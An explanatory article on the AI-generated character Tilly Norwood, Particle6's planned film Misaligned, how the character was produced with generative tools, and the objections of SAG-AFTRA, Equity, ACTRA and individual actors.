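# Misaligned: the AI-generated character Tilly Norwood's first feature film and the dispute over it

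## The film, the character and the studio in brief

*Misaligned* is a feature film in development at Particle6, a London studio that makes television, film and advertising with artificial intelligence. On 6 July 2026 the studio announced that the lead would be played by Tilly Norwood, a character it made with generative AI (software that produces new images, video, sound or text) and promotes as an actress. Stein (2026) reported the news that day in *AI-Generated Tilly Norwood to Make History in Feature Film Debut ‘Misaligned’*. The dispute over the character had begun nine months earlier, in September 2025, when SAG-AFTRA, the main US actors' union, declared that she was "not an actor" and accused her makers of using "stolen performances to put actors out of work" (TheWrap, *SAG-AFTRA Refutes the Idea of ‘AI Actors’ Like Tilly Norwood*). The studio's founder, Eline van der Velden, says in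 CBS News' *Tilly Norwood's creator insists the AI actor is creating Hollywood jobs* that the character creates work for Hollywood's creative trades and takes none from actors. The film intensified the dispute because a person could have played the leading role.

Most public information about *Misaligned* comes from one press release, which Televisual's *Particle6 announces feature starring AI character* (2026) reproduces at length. In it, Particle6 describes the film as a comedy-drama about an AI being who abandons her guardrails, and gives its status as "early development". In September 2026 the official Tilly Norwood website still listed the film as "in development", along with a short film, *Architectrix*. Many films never get past that stage, so the release is a good guide to what Particle6 intends but a poor one to what will reach a screen.

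### Particle6 and Xicoia

For years Particle6 was a fairly conventional small production company. In an older profile for Pact, the trade body for British independent producers, the company said it made science and comedy programmes for young audiences and regularly supplied Amazon Prime, BBC Education and BBC Three. Its hits included *The Gender Bias Riddle*, with 14 million views, and *Putting It Out There*, with 10 million. The new technologies it mentioned at the time were virtual reality and NFTs. Televisual also credited it with *Look See Wow!*, a series for Sky Kids, and UK production work for the video game *Genshin Impact*.

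Sources differ on when Particle6 was founded, though the date does not affect the dispute. The company's own site gives 2015. IBC's *Eline van der Velden*, a speaker profile for a broadcasting trade show, puts the launch after November 2016, when the sale of the video platform she was running freed her to start something new. The company may have existed on paper before she gave it her full attention, but that is a guess.

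Particle6 now calls itself an AI-first studio and has more than 30 staff, a mix of programme makers, actors and technologists. Most of what it sells is unrelated to Tilly Norwood: reconstructions of historical events for documentaries, landscapes made without location filming, simulated car crashes and avatars for brands. For example, it used AI on *Two Sides of History* for the channel Sky History. Van der Velden says she has always wanted the character to show the creative industry what AI can do at a given moment, which also advertises the studio.

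The studio's claims about the technology have changed. In April 2025, in Drop Media's *You Won't Need a Crew to Make a Hit Show* (2025), van der Velden predicted that one person would soon be able to make a £50 million film in a bedroom. In the July 2026 release, she says that AI can support high-end drama only with a great deal of human craft and time, and *Misaligned* is to have a crew of film and television professionals working beside AI specialists. The earlier remark was a forecast, so the two statements don't flatly contradict each other, but the date matters when quoting the studio on how many people AI filmmaking needs.

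Van der Velden is Particle6's chief executive, Tom Davidson is chief commercial officer and oversees film and television, and Sarina Da Costa Gomez, a brand designer, became the first executive creative director in March 2026, according to Bhavnani (2026), in *Particle6 appoints Da Costa Gomez as Executive Creative Director*. In its published principles, the studio promises to respect likeness and consent, to disclose where AI has shaped a piece of work, and to do "no copying". Its critics say it broke the last of these promises when it made Tilly Norwood.

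Van der Velden founded Xicoia, which makes the characters, in February 2025 and launched it publicly that September. Press accounts often describe it as Particle6's AI talent division, though at the launch she presented it as a separate business alongside the studio, according to Advanced Television's *Particle6's Eline van der Velden launching AI talent studio* (2025). Its stated purpose was to "create, manage and monetise" digital stars. A talent agency also manages and monetises its clients, but it doesn't create them and can't own them. The characters run on DeepFame, Particle6 software that gives an avatar a personality and lets it hold unscripted conversations.

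The launch plan called for more than 40 such personas in a shared fictional universe, where events in one character's life could affect another's. Particle6 now calls that universe the Tillyverse, and *Misaligned* is set in it. If the plan holds, the film will also start a franchise. IBC reported that by July 2026 Xicoia had hired Mark Whelan, a former Amazon Prime Video executive, to run strategy and operations. Accounts differ on whether to credit Xicoia or Particle6 with the character, but for most purposes this makes little difference because Van der Velden founded and runs both.

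### Eline van der Velden

Van der Velden is a Dutch actress, comedian and producer from Curaçao who moved to Britain at 14 to study drama and musical theatre. She completed a master's degree in physics at Imperial College London in 2008, then spent a year in Lausanne working on a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma in a magnetic field so that its atoms fuse. After that she went back to acting, with parts in Dutch television series such as *Overspel* and *De Troon*, and trained in improvised comedy in Los Angeles.

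Her breakthrough was Miss Holland, a comic character she created in 2012 and played herself to parody beauty standards. The show won Best Online Comedy at the 2013 Lovie Awards, a European prize for internet work, and BBC Three later picked it up. She moved into producing at Endemol Beyond, where she launched YouTube shows for the influencer KSI and others. She then became managing director of the video platform Makers Channel, which was sold before Particle6 was founded.

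This history explains much of how she defends Tilly Norwood. She told Priestley in *Tilly is my Mickey Mouse* that playing comedy characters had always been her favourite part of the work, and that the new character was "an extension of me in a way". When the music video of March 2026 revived the criticism, she answered that people were taking the character "far too seriously". ABC News' *AI-generated 'actress' Tilly Norwood making feature film debut in 'Misaligned'* (2026) quoted the remark in July. On this view Tilly is, like Miss Holland, a comic character that a performer invents and plays. The unions compare Tilly with a human actor up for the same part, so the two sides often talk past each other.

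### Casting a character the studio owns

Casting normally involves a producer with a role to fill and an actor who offers their time, face and voice, usually through an agent. They negotiate a fee, dates and what the actor will and won't do on screen, and either can turn down the deal.

Particle6 cast its own creation, Tilly Norwood, as the lead in *Misaligned*, a film it is developing around the character. It hired no actor for the role, so it had no fee to negotiate with an agent. Van der Velden has said, "Tilly is my Mickey Mouse, and I am building the next Disney." The owner also sells to both supporters and critics through the character's website, which offers a Tilly hat and an Anti-Tilly hat at £18 each.

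The casting is therefore no evidence of demand from the rest of the film industry, because no outside producer chose the character over available actresses. In September 2026 Van der Velden presented the character again at the Zurich Film Festival, an appearance covered in The A.V. Club's *AI bot Tilly Norwood would love to work with Tom Holland*. At about the same time, she said that the character had received an enormous number of offers over the past year, and that the studio had refused every part in a traditional film because it had not made the character for that. Nieuws.nl's *AI-actrice Tilly Norwood krijgt 'veel aanbiedingen'* (2026) reports these remarks, originally made to the trade site Deadline, but names no producer who made an offer. Her account may well be accurate, but so far her word is the only evidence for it.

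Tilly Norwood's performances can involve a human actor. Van der Velden described two ways of producing them. One is to type instructions and hope for a good result. The other is performance capture, in which a person acts and the software lays the character over the recording. Van der Velden often does this acting herself. Particle6's release, as Televisual printed it, named no performer behind the lead in *Misaligned*, but someone may still act the part.

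The comparison with Mickey Mouse is a good argument against the objection that a studio shouldn't own its star, since animation studios have always owned theirs. But Tilly Norwood looks like a young woman and is cast in roles written for one, while nobody watching a cartoon mouse thinks of the actor who might have had the part. Mickey also has a human voice actor, who is paid.

### The terms and the organisations

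A synthetic performer is a computer-generated figure that looks like a human actor but is not a recognisable real person. Tilly Norwood is the best-known example. A digital replica is a computer-generated copy of a particular real performer's voice or appearance. Xicoia also works on replicas, and said at its launch that several Hollywood stars wanted its help to appear on screen as their younger selves. A performer can consent to a replica or refuse it, and can charge a fee. Because a synthetic performer is not supposed to copy any identifiable person, the unions have had to look for another way to get a say.

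Union contracts define a synthetic performer more narrowly than ordinary speech does. According to SAG-AFTRA's bulletin for members, *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Synthetic Performer vs Digital Replica* (2024), a synthetic performer must be "wholly synthetic and not based on an actual performer". The definition excludes any character voiced by a live performer. A character created to resemble an actual performer counts as a replica and falls under the replica rules. The classification of the lead of *Misaligned* therefore depends on facts that are unsettled or in dispute, such as who will voice it.

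SAG-AFTRA, the Screen Actors Guild and the American Federation of Television and Radio Artists, represents about 160,000 actors, creators and other media professionals, according to Fortune (2025). It negotiates with the AMPTP, the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which bargains on behalf of hundreds of film, television and streaming producers, including the major studios, and handles nearly sixty industry-wide agreements. SAG-AFTRA's rules on synthetic performers are in its contracts, which bind only the companies that have signed them, known as signatory producers. A signatory producer must notify the union before using a synthetic performer and give it a chance to bargain. New terms in 2026 also require the producer to show that the synthetic performer brings "significant additional value", a phrase the contract leaves undefined, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s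 New AI Protections*.

Equity is the British counterpart and the union in Particle6's home country. It has nearly 50,000 members, according to the website of the TUC, the federation of British trade unions. Its members include actors, dancers, directors, stage managers and puppeteers.

Three technical terms come up throughout the dispute. A generative model is software that learns patterns from many examples and produces new text, images, video or sound. Training data are the examples it learns from; van der Velden told Priestley that image tools learn the shape of a female face from "billions and billions" of pieces of data. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A system that does otherwise is misaligned, which is where the film gets its title.

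The unions' complaint about stolen work concerns the training data. Van der Velden often replies that she wanted an original face and copied nobody's likeness. Even if that is true, it doesn't answer the complaint, since a model can be trained on thousands of performances and produce a face that belongs to none of the performers.

Real AI systems also have guardrails like those in the plot, in the form of training and filters meant to prevent unwanted behaviour. Visitors to the character's website can talk to it, and in Priestley's interview van der Velden describes guardrails that keep it off certain topics. The heroine of *Misaligned* gets into trouble by giving up much the same kind of restraint.

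### Main events, February 2025 to September 2026

- February 2025: Van der Velden founds Xicoia.
- July 2025: The character first appears on Instagram.
- 30 July 2025: "AI Commissioner", a comedy sketch with the character in it, comes out online.
- 27 September 2025: Van der Velden presents Xicoia and the character at the Zurich Summit, part of the Zurich Film Festival.
- 30 September 2025: SAG-AFTRA condemns the character.
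- March 2026: The character's first music video, "Take the Lead", comes out.
- 16 March 2026: SAG-AFTRA and the AMPTP announce the end of a run of bargaining sessions.
- By May 2026: SAG-AFTRA and the AMPTP reach an agreement with new terms on synthetic performers.
- 6 July 2026: Particle6 announces *Misaligned*.
- September 2026: Van der Velden presents the character in Zurich for a second time.
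- September 2026: The character's website still lists *Misaligned* as in development.

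## How Tilly Norwood was made, 2025

Van der Velden's team picked a face for Tilly Norwood from many AI-generated portraits, then used programs from other companies to put that face into new pictures, animate them and give the character a voice. Particle6 says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it creates no proprietary tools and that its expertise is in joining third-party platforms into pipelines.

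That seems at odds with Advanced Television's description of DeepFame, at Xicoia's launch, as a "proprietary avatar personality engine". DeepFame may be a layer of instructions and connections on top of other companies' models. *An Interview with Tilly Norwood (Part 1)* (Brodesser-Akner, 2026), a profile first published in the New York Times Magazine, is consistent with that reading. It reports that in the version of the character that holds live conversations, ChatGPT supplies the replies, ElevenLabs the voice and a company called Tavus the face on the screen.

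### Choosing a face

Van der Velden had the idea after a London conference in 2024, where she first saw video that AI had generated from a written prompt. As she told Brodesser-Akner, she began by informing ChatGPT that the two of them were going to make "the most famous actress together". She asked for symmetrical features, clear skin, green eyes and long hair. The first results were poor. One looked like anime and another like a fantasy video game character. A later prompt asked for dark hair, brown eyes and a smile, and produced a face she liked. She then refined it, asking for realistic pores among other changes.

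Many attempts failed. Some figures had three legs or a second head, one had six fingers on a hand, and many came back half-dressed. PrimeTimer also quotes van der Velden as saying at an industry event in December 2025 that many versions were "too beautiful" or lacked a girl-next-door quality. On 6 March 2025, minutes after asking for freckles, she told her staff that the character had a name.

The way image generators work helps explain the number of attempts. Most at the time used a method called diffusion. In training, developers add visual noise to pictures and the model learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the prompt. Van der Velden told Priestley that the network "de-noises" a picture to bring out finer detail. Each run normally starts from different noise, so repeating a prompt produces a different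 woman. A user who dislikes the result can reword the prompt or run it again.

The team did this about 2,000 times. Every account attributes the figure to van der Velden, but some say "almost" 2,000 and others "over" 2,000, so it is best read as a round estimate. She attributed the high count to the tools of early 2025, which were worse at consistency than later ones. The number refers to versions of the character, though WDEF's *AI actor Tilly Norwood set to star in first feature film* describes 2,000 iterations "of the AI tool", which wrongly suggests that the team rebuilt the software each time.

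### Keeping the same face

An AI-generated character's face has to stay the same in images with different rooms, clothes and angles. A written description won't reliably reproduce it.

Studios commonly use a reference image to keep a character's face the same across scenes. The user uploads an approved picture with the prompt, and the generator reproduces the face in the new scene without any change to the model. The alternative is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of pictures of one subject until a chosen word reliably produces that face. If the person is invented, the studio first has to generate those pictures and discard the ones that don't match.

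Particle6's disclosures suggest that it used reference images to make Tilly Norwood. The main source is a July 2025 interview, Broadcast International's *Particle 6 wants AI creation Tilly Norwood…*, which lists the software used for the character's first sketch. The list includes Runway and Flux for "character variations/copies", and van der Velden says in the interview that "with characters you can just take them from photographs". She also told Priestley that anyone could upload a picture of the character as a reference to Veo 3, Google's video generator, though her point was that the picture is under copyright.

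Particle6 has not said that it fine-tuned any AI models, though the practice is standard elsewhere. VICE's *Meet Tilly Norwood, the AI Actress Making Hollywood Very Nervous* says the team spent months "fine-tuning Tilly's face and performance" with ten AI programs, but "fine-tuning" here seems to mean only making small adjustments.

### Two meanings of "trained"

The word "trained" causes more confusion because people use it in two senses. A technology company trains a general model by running vast numbers of images, clips or sentences through it and adjusting its internal numbers until the output resembles them. SAG-AFTRA meant this when it called the character the product of a program "trained on the work of countless professional performers". People also use the word when a studio refines one character by looking at results, rewording prompts and keeping the pictures its staff like, which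 does not change the model's internal numbers.

Van der Velden has stressed, in Priestley's paraphrase, that the character "has not been trained on any proprietary data". That may well be true of her own studio's work, but the unions object to how Google, OpenAI and others trained the models she used.

The claim that the team taught the character to act is ambiguous in the same way. In CBS News' *There's a new face in Hollywood, generated by AI*, the reporter says that after about 2,000 iterations van der Velden "began to teach her to act", and WDEF's report has a similar phrase. CBS showed test clips in which the team tried out emotions on the character. "We didn't think the acting was very good at all," van der Velden said of them.

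Making those clips didn't teach the character anything, because generating a clip doesn't change the model behind it. The team may well have learned which words produce convincing tears. The next attempt could come out better because someone had found a better prompt, because a company had released a better model, or by luck. The talking version of the character seemed different to Brodesser-Akner on the second day of interviews, but it had "grown" only because an executive had edited its ChatGPT prompts after the first. If Particle6 did fine-tune a model on clips of the character, it would be more accurate to say that the clips taught it.

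### The sketch "AI Commissioner"

"AI Commissioner", released on 30 July 2025, is a two-minute parody of television development and Tilly Norwood's first screen role. Executives struggling to find a hit discover that AI can do the whole job for less than the catering budget of the restaurant drama *The Bear*. They then unveil their star, Norwood, an entirely artificial actress who waves and smiles. In *AI actress enters a male-dominated world. She’s excited. I’m horrified*, Ahmed points out a darker joke in which the AI has trouble with "consent in romantic scenes" and the producers "just ignored that". Software generated the entire cast, which at one point numbered almost 20 characters.

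Broadcast International's list makes it possible to match most steps to a product.

| Step | Software named for the sketch | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Script | ChatGPT | Confirmed |
| Still pictures of the cast | Imagen 4 | Confirmed |
| Further pictures of the same characters and settings | Runway, Flux | Confirmed; no mention of fine-tuning |
| Video from stills or text | Seedance, Veo 3 | Confirmed |
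| Voices | Veo 3, ElevenLabs | Confirmed |
| Matching lips to a replaced voice | None | Standard practice only |
| Sound repair, editing and colour | Adobe Podcast, Premiere Pro | Confirmed |
| Raising the resolution | Topaz Bloom, Topaz Video AI | Confirmed |

Van der Velden called ChatGPT "sort of a writing partner". She told it the topics, the audience and what people in television find funny about their own business. It returned ideas, which she revised much as an executive producer would, with comments from many other people, so the script was not ChatGPT's work alone.

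The team could generate the video from stills. An image-to-video model such as Seedance, from the Chinese company ByteDance, takes a still and generates frames that could plausibly follow, usually with a prompt describing the action. Veo 3 can do this too, or start from text alone. Animating stills is normal in the industry. Kartel.ai, a Californian firm that makes AI advertising, did it for CBS. The firm collected the reporter's Instagram photographs with her permission, generated stills of her in a coffee shop, and animated them with movements that an engineer had recorded on a phone.

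Veo 3 generates speech and picture together, which probably explains why the list contains no separate lip-matching program. ElevenLabs handled "voice copies + fixes". A copied voice helps a character sound the same from clip to clip, but a new recording won't fit the old lip movements exactly. The usual remedy is a lip-sync model, which blanks out the mouth and draws a new one to suit the sound. Traces of the old mouth can survive the blanking. *JUST-DUB-IT* (2026), a paper on a dubbing system, showed this by covering a speaker's lips with a green patch. Green light glowed around the newly drawn mouth until the surrounding area was cleared too. Whether Particle6 redrew any mouths in the sketch is unknown.

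Most of the labour seems to have gone into the line readings. In one line, the narrator wonders whether the character can cry on Graham Norton's chat show. The first version put the emphasis in the wrong place and lacked the doubt the joke needed, so van der Velden kept looking for words to describe the emotion. She compared it to instructing an actor. Unlike on a normal shoot, she could still rewrite a line during the edit and generate it again.

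She estimated that the sketch took her about a month in total. At that pace, one person would need nearly four years to make a 90-minute film, although a full-time team would be faster.

Press reports disagree on how many tools the team used. The interview gives the first-hand figure of ten pieces of AI software, and the sketch's list has ten rows. One row pairs Runway with Flux, so the list names eleven products, and one of those, Premiere Pro, is a conventional editing program. Ahmed's count of nine, which covers characters, voices and visuals, is probably the ten rows without ChatGPT. JoBlo's *Will Hollywood start signing AI-generated actors?* (2025) put the number at "over 10" and applied it to the character itself. But Google released Imagen 4 and Veo 3 in May 2025, more than two months after the team had settled on the face, so the sketch's list can't also be a record of how the face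 was made.

### What reviewers saw, and why it happened

The sketch got bad reviews. Stuart Heritage of The Guardian called it technically competent but "relentlessly unfunny to watch", with "sloppily written, woodenly delivered dialogue". He noticed the character's teeth "blurring into a single white block". PC Gamer's *The AI industry's latest curse on humanity is a fake 'actress'* criticized the stilted lines and the wide mouth movements that made each performer's skeleton seem "on the verge of breaking free". The A.V. Club saw a "hideous uncanny valley effect", the unease an almost human figure can cause, in how the bodies and mouths moved.

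Particle6 hasn't published which program made which shot, so any diagnosis has to rely on research into similar systems. That research explains the teeth fairly convincingly. To save computing power, most video generators shrink each frame to a much smaller grid of numbers, generate the video in that form, and expand the result at the end. *HighSync* (2026), a lip-sync system, reduces a frame of 512 by 512 pixels to a grid of 64 by 64, so each cell stands for a block of eight by eight pixels. A mouth 64 pixels across is only eight cells wide, and those cells must represent the lips and every visible tooth, so the thin dark lines between the teeth are easily lost.

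Other models show the same pattern. In *GRACE* (2026), a method for compressing video more tightly, small objects such as distant faces, thin structures and the lettering on signs often break up, while the overall scene and its motion stay intact. The nonsense lettering that JoBlo spotted in pictures on the character's website may have a related cause.

Teeth are also hard to generate in motion, because they have to keep their shape while the lips slide over them and the jaw moves. Fused teeth are such a common fault that *TBDub* (2026), another dubbing system, is trained to repair them. Its developers take clean footage, smear the mouth so that the upper and lower teeth merge or the lips stick to them, and train the model to recover the original. Particle6's final step, putting the video through software that raises its resolution, may have made the teeth look worse. According to *TaoMate-FVSR*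 (2026), a paper on repairing videos of faces, sharpening indistinct teeth can accentuate the errors.

The exaggerated mouths probably come from how developers train these models. The usual training score measures how well the model reconstructs the whole picture. The mouth is a small part of that picture, so a jaw that drops too far hardly affects the score. *MoCoTalk* (2026), which describes a system for generating talking heads, reports that this kind of score gives "only weak supervision" of fine mouth movement. It adds a second score, for which lip-reading software compares the generated mouth with the real one. Prompts don't control mouth movement precisely either. Van der Velden could ask for more doubt in a voice, but "more doubtful" doesn't specify how far a mouth should open.

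It is harder to blame the technology for the flat dialogue. A language model learns to produce plausible text, and plausible text is often predictable, which is bad for jokes. Charlie Brooker, the creator of *Black Mirror*, once asked ChatGPT for an episode of his series. Fortune (2023) reported that he found the result plausible at first glance, then decided that the software's method was to take the synopses of existing episodes and "sort of mush them together". His explanation is loose, since a language model can produce such a pastiche from patterns it learned in training, without looking anything up. He was also using a much older version of ChatGPT. Van der Velden, an experienced comedy writer, spent weeks revising the script with other people's comments, so people may have written some of the weak jokes.

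The wooden delivery may come from the way the sketch was made. Actors in a scene listen to one another and time their replies, but for "AI Commissioner" van der Velden divided the script among the characters and prompted each one separately, so the timing between speakers had to come largely from the edit. She told Broadcast International that the sketch "wouldn't have worked at all" if the cast had spoken "in a wooden way".

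### What has improved since

Google, Runway and ByteDance, which all supplied software for the sketch, released new video models in 2026, according to PYMNTS's *An AI With No Body Just Landed a Movie Deal*. That February, The New York Times (2026) ran an article on why an AI video of Tom Cruise battling Brad Pitt had spooked Hollywood.

*An Interview with Tilly Norwood (Part 2)* (2026), the second half of the magazine profile, gives the best account of what this meant for Tilly Norwood. Brodesser-Akner asked the character to play a breakup, with no human performer behind it, and got four versions within four seconds. Most were passable, but none was great. Brodesser-Akner thought AI acting had improved "by magnitudes in just the past year", enough for a streaming show that people half-watch, but not for *Citizen Kane*. This is one writer's impression of one scene, but it is much kinder than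 the reviews of "AI Commissioner".

*Real-Time Generation of Streamable Talking Portrait Video with Reference-Guided Deep Compression VAEs* (2026) shows how some of the old faults can be reduced. Its system turns one or more pictures of a person and a recording of speech into a talking portrait in real time. It compresses video by a factor of 768, against about 48 for popular general-purpose models. On the account above, that much compression should ruin the teeth, but the system can recover details of the face because it also uses the reference pictures when it compresses and rebuilds the video. A studio with one recurring character and any number of approved pictures of it is well placed to use this kind of method.

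The length of a feature film remains a problem. IBM's *AI actor Tilly Norwood is getting a feature film* (2026) notes that viewers must believe they are watching the same character for more than 90 minutes, even if several AI systems produce different parts of the performance. Small faces are also still difficult. In November 2026, *TaoMate-FVSR* listed implausible teeth and badly matched lips among the defects of generated video, and noted that faces may stay poorly resolved when they fill only a little of the frame. A close-up of Tilly Norwood is therefore likely to look more convincing than a wide shot of the character crossing a crowded room.

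## The Zurich launch and the actors' backlash, September to November 2025

Two months after "AI Commissioner" came out, Tilly Norwood had just over 1,400 followers on Instagram and 16 friends on Facebook, according to TheWrap's *AI ‘Actress’ Tilly Norwood Will Be Signed by an Agency*. On 27 September 2025, van der Velden told the Zurich Summit that an agency would soon represent the character. Three days later, the main US actors' union condemned it.

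### The agency claim

Diana Lodderhose of the trade site Deadline interviewed van der Velden on stage. Van der Velden said that people in boardrooms had dismissed AI as "nothing" in February, but by May were telling her, "We need to do something with you guys." Barraclough (2025) reported in *AI Actress Tilly Norwood Debuts at Zurich Summit* that she then promised to name the character's agency within a few months.

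Taken literally, that means an agency had already agreed. Broadcast, a British trade magazine, understood it that way and reported that a traditional agency had "come on board". Deadline's headline, "Talent Agents Circle AI Actress Tilly Norwood", claimed less but still presented the agents' interest as fact. Van der Velden was the only source for both versions, and she named no agency.

Nicholas Quah complained in Vulture on 2 October that Deadline had published the supposed interest "as fact without verification", and that the story had then "metastasized into a full-fledged cyberpunk news cycle". Pajiba's *Melissa Barrera and others express hostility toward AI actress Tilly Norwood* called the headline "specious" and suggested that van der Velden was trying to "wish an agent into existence". The criticism seems fair, because Lodderhose had covered Xicoia's launch two days before the interview,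 so Deadline was better placed than most outlets to ask for names.

The agencies that spoke publicly all refused to sign Norwood. Leaders of WME, one of Hollywood's largest, ruled it out on 30 September, according to TheWrap's *WME Won’t Sign AI Actress Tilly Norwood, Leaders Say* (2025). "We represent humans," said co-chairman Richard Weitz, who added that nobody had approached WME about the character. Leslie Siebert, president of the Gersh Agency, called the creation "frightening" and said Gersh wouldn't sign it either. An agent for A-list actors told Variety that only one producer had ever brought it up, according to The Contrarian's *Split Screen*.

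In a November interview with Deadline, van der Velden still said "lots of agencies" were interested. Gizmodo's *The AI Actress Tilly Norwood Is Getting a Whole Tillyverse* noted that the character was unsigned when Particle6 announced the Tillyverse early in 2026. That April, Marie Claire's *Is Tilly Norwood the Most Dangerous “Actress” in Hollywood?* reported that van der Velden had declined to name the agencies. The announcement she promised never came, and no agency is publicly known to have signed the character since. Some smaller agencies may well have asked for a meeting, perhaps out of curiosity.

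Neither WME nor Gersh ruled out synthetic performers permanently. WME's president, Mark Shapiro, called the idea "ridiculous" but predicted in the same answer that an AI actor would arrive at some point. Siebert, of Gersh, said the question would "keep coming up".

The dispute made the character famous without an agent's help. Its Instagram account had more than 33,000 followers by the Tuesday after the Zurich launch, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘AI actor’ Tilly Norwood stirs outrage in Hollywood* (2025). By April 2026 it had nearly 100,000, though it is unknown how many of them like the character.

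### SAG-AFTRA's statement, claim by claim

The statement that SAG-AFTRA (2025) issued on 30 September is only three paragraphs long, but it mixes claims of very different kinds.

| Claim | Kind |
|---|---|
| Tilly Norwood is "not an actor" but a computer-generated character | Definition |
| The program behind it learned from the work of "countless professional performers", without permission or payment | Fact |
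| It has no life experience and no emotion | Fact |
| Audiences, "from what we've seen", aren't interested | Fact about the time, with an implied prediction |
| It puts actors out of work and devalues human artistry | Prediction |
| Signatory producers must give notice and bargain before using a synthetic performer | Law, in the form of a contract |

The first claim is about how to use a word, so no evidence could refute it. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's national executive director, told ITWeb that because acting is "a craft shaped by memory, vulnerability, curiosity and choice", calling a synthetic figure an actor erases the difference between expression and simulation. Van der Velden hardly contested the unions' position. "I don't disagree with them necessarily," she told The Ankler, a Hollywood newsletter, but her companies kept promoting the character as an actress.

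The claim about training is a factual one, but the statement gave no evidence for it and named no performance. Van der Velden later came close to conceding it. In CP24's *Creator defends AI actor Tilly Norwood after feature film backlash* (2026), she acknowledged that she knew little about the data behind her team's tools and said people would have to accept that the software had "been trained on all of us". The word "stolen" also implies that the developers needed permission.

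Nobody has seriously disputed that the character lacks emotion, despite a Facebook post in its name about "feeling very real emotions right now". But this matters less than it seems to, because viewers respond to what they see on a face, and when a production uses performance capture, a person with emotions is giving the performance.

The union had little evidence about audiences, since the character had appeared only in one two-minute sketch and some short clips. Michigan Public (2025) noted that the clips showed only monologues to camera, so nobody could tell whether the character could play a scene with another actor. Dominic Lees, who studies AI on screen at the University of Reading, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the technology hadn't yet "achieved believability". Bad reviews of early work are weak evidence of how audiences will react once the technology is believable.

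The claim about jobs conflicts somewhat with the claim about audiences, because a performer nobody wants to watch can't take many leading roles. The two claims are more compatible for smaller roles, where viewers pay less attention. In late October the businessman Kevin O'Leary argued for replacing background actors with AI and said nobody would notice "100 Norwell Tillies". Hume (2025), in *Would you watch a film with an AI actor?*, thought that entry-level and mid-level acting jobs could vanish, along with work in make-up, costume, lighting and set design.

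Van der Velden predicts the opposite, that AI will create work for actors. She told The Ankler that a film short of 20 or 30 percent of its budget would normally drop its most expensive scenes, but if Particle6 made those scenes with AI, the film would go ahead and "more actors" would find work. That is plausible for a film that would otherwise collapse. It fits less well with another Particle6 claim, reported by The Telegraph, that using Tilly Norwood could cut production costs by 90 percent. Wages are a large part of production costs, so a saving on that scale would have to come partly from people's pay. Both predictions could also come true, with more films and fewer people working on each, but in 2025 nobody had the figures to test either one.

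In the last claim, SAG-AFTRA reminds producers of its contract terms, which don't forbid synthetic performers. In one copy of the statement, the union says its contracts "generally require" notice and bargaining, which leaves room for exceptions, but TheWrap and Broadcast printed a version without "generally".

OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 on the same day as the statement. In October, TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's Sean Astin Condemns Sora 2's 'Opt-Out' Copyright Model* covered a memo to members from Crabtree-Ireland and Sean Astin, SAG-AFTRA's president. They attacked OpenAI for using copyrighted work unless its owners objected, and they wanted AI companies to ask first. They applied the same principle to Tilly Norwood, which they called a "synthetic construct" built on work taken without permission, credit or compensation.

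### Equity and ACTRA

Van der Velden told Priestley that the first reaction in Britain had been "relaxed" because people there were used to small budgets. But by 2 October both Equity and ACTRA, the union of Canadian screen and radio performers, had condemned the character. Van der Velden also faced a question about public money, since Particle6 had received a £120,000 grant from the British Film Institute. She said that none of it had gone into the character, which she described as self-funded.

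Equity focused on where the material used to create the character came from. In its statement, which Comics Beat's *The EU and Canadian performers unions also reject the use of AI* printed in full, the union demanded "transparency, consent, and remuneration". It was supporting a member who believed that the character used her image and performance without permission. It was also pressing Pact, the producers' trade body, for minimum standards on AI, and lobbying the government for stronger performers' rights. Its general secretary, Paul Fleming, said Equity had looked at using data protection law to make companies disclose their sources. This is a practical approach because performers can't object to the use of their work unless they know about it.

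In an interview quoted by mxdwn, Shannon Sailing, Equity's organiser for audio and new media, said of Tilly Norwood, "She is an AI tool. Or it is an AI tool."

ACTRA called for legislation, and its chief negotiator, Marie Kelly, wanted stronger moral rights, which let creators and performers claim credit for their work and object to its distortion. In a statement carried by TheWrap's *AI Actress Tilly Norwood Rejected by More Acting Unions*, she described the character as "nothing but lines of code, wrongfully based and programmed from actual human performance". (This description is loose, since a generative model consists mostly of numbers set in training.) She also complained that actors, who have always competed with thousands of other actors, now face a competitor that doesn't eat or pay taxes.

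None of the three unions opposed all use of AI. Kelly said, "We are not against AI," and Equity accepts generative AI as a tool for human creators. But a model trained entirely on licensed and paid-for performances wouldn't satisfy them, because it would address only the complaint about consent, not the complaint about actors being replaced.

### What individual actors objected to

Emily Blunt learned of the character on a Variety podcast, when the hosts asked her to read a report about it aloud. "Good Lord, we're screwed," she said, and begged agencies to "stop taking away our human connection". Told that the character was meant to be the next Scarlett Johansson, she replied, "But we already have Scarlett Johansson." Smith (2025) recorded the exchange in *Hollywood erupts as talent agents circle ‘AI actor’ Tilly Norwood*. SAG-AFTRA made the same point as Blunt when it said the character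 "doesn't solve any 'problem'", since the film industry has no shortage of actresses. The industry is often short of money, however, and van der Velden says she is solving that problem.

Mara Wilson, who starred in *Matilda* as a child, asked about the "hundreds of living young women whose faces were composited together" to make the character: "You couldn't hire any of them?" Image generators don't combine faces this way, but her question doesn't depend on the method, because a young actress could have played the part in "AI Commissioner".

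Melissa Barrera urged actors to leave any agent who signed the character, and Natasha Lyonne said that "all guilds" should boycott such an agency. Agencies depend on commission from human clients, so they had reason to take this threat seriously, though there is no evidence that it caused the refusals from WME and Gersh. Lyonne was then directing *Uncanny Valley*, a film intended to combine "ethical" AI with traditional techniques. Her position is consistent if she objects to using AI to replace actors, which is also the limit the unions set.

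Jameela Jamil raised a different objection at the Web Summit in Lisbon in November, calling the character "a teenage-looking girl who can't say no to a type of sex scene" (Rastogi, *Jameela Jamil Criticizes AI Actress, Questions Consent in Sex Scenes*). She added that it couldn't ask for more money either, and thought it telling that its makers had started with a young woman. Chelsea Edmundson, another actor, had said much the same in September. Wilson, whose face had been edited into pornography by the time she was 12, returned to the point in Marie Claire.

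The objection matters because of what happens to real women. An actress can turn down a nude scene partly because the producer needs her, and because agents, unions and intimacy coordinators (specialists who plan and supervise sex scenes) support her. A convincing substitute that can be used for any scene weakens her position even if no producer ever uses it. The objection fails if taken literally, because Norwood, like a character in a novel or cartoon, isn't a person who could refuse.

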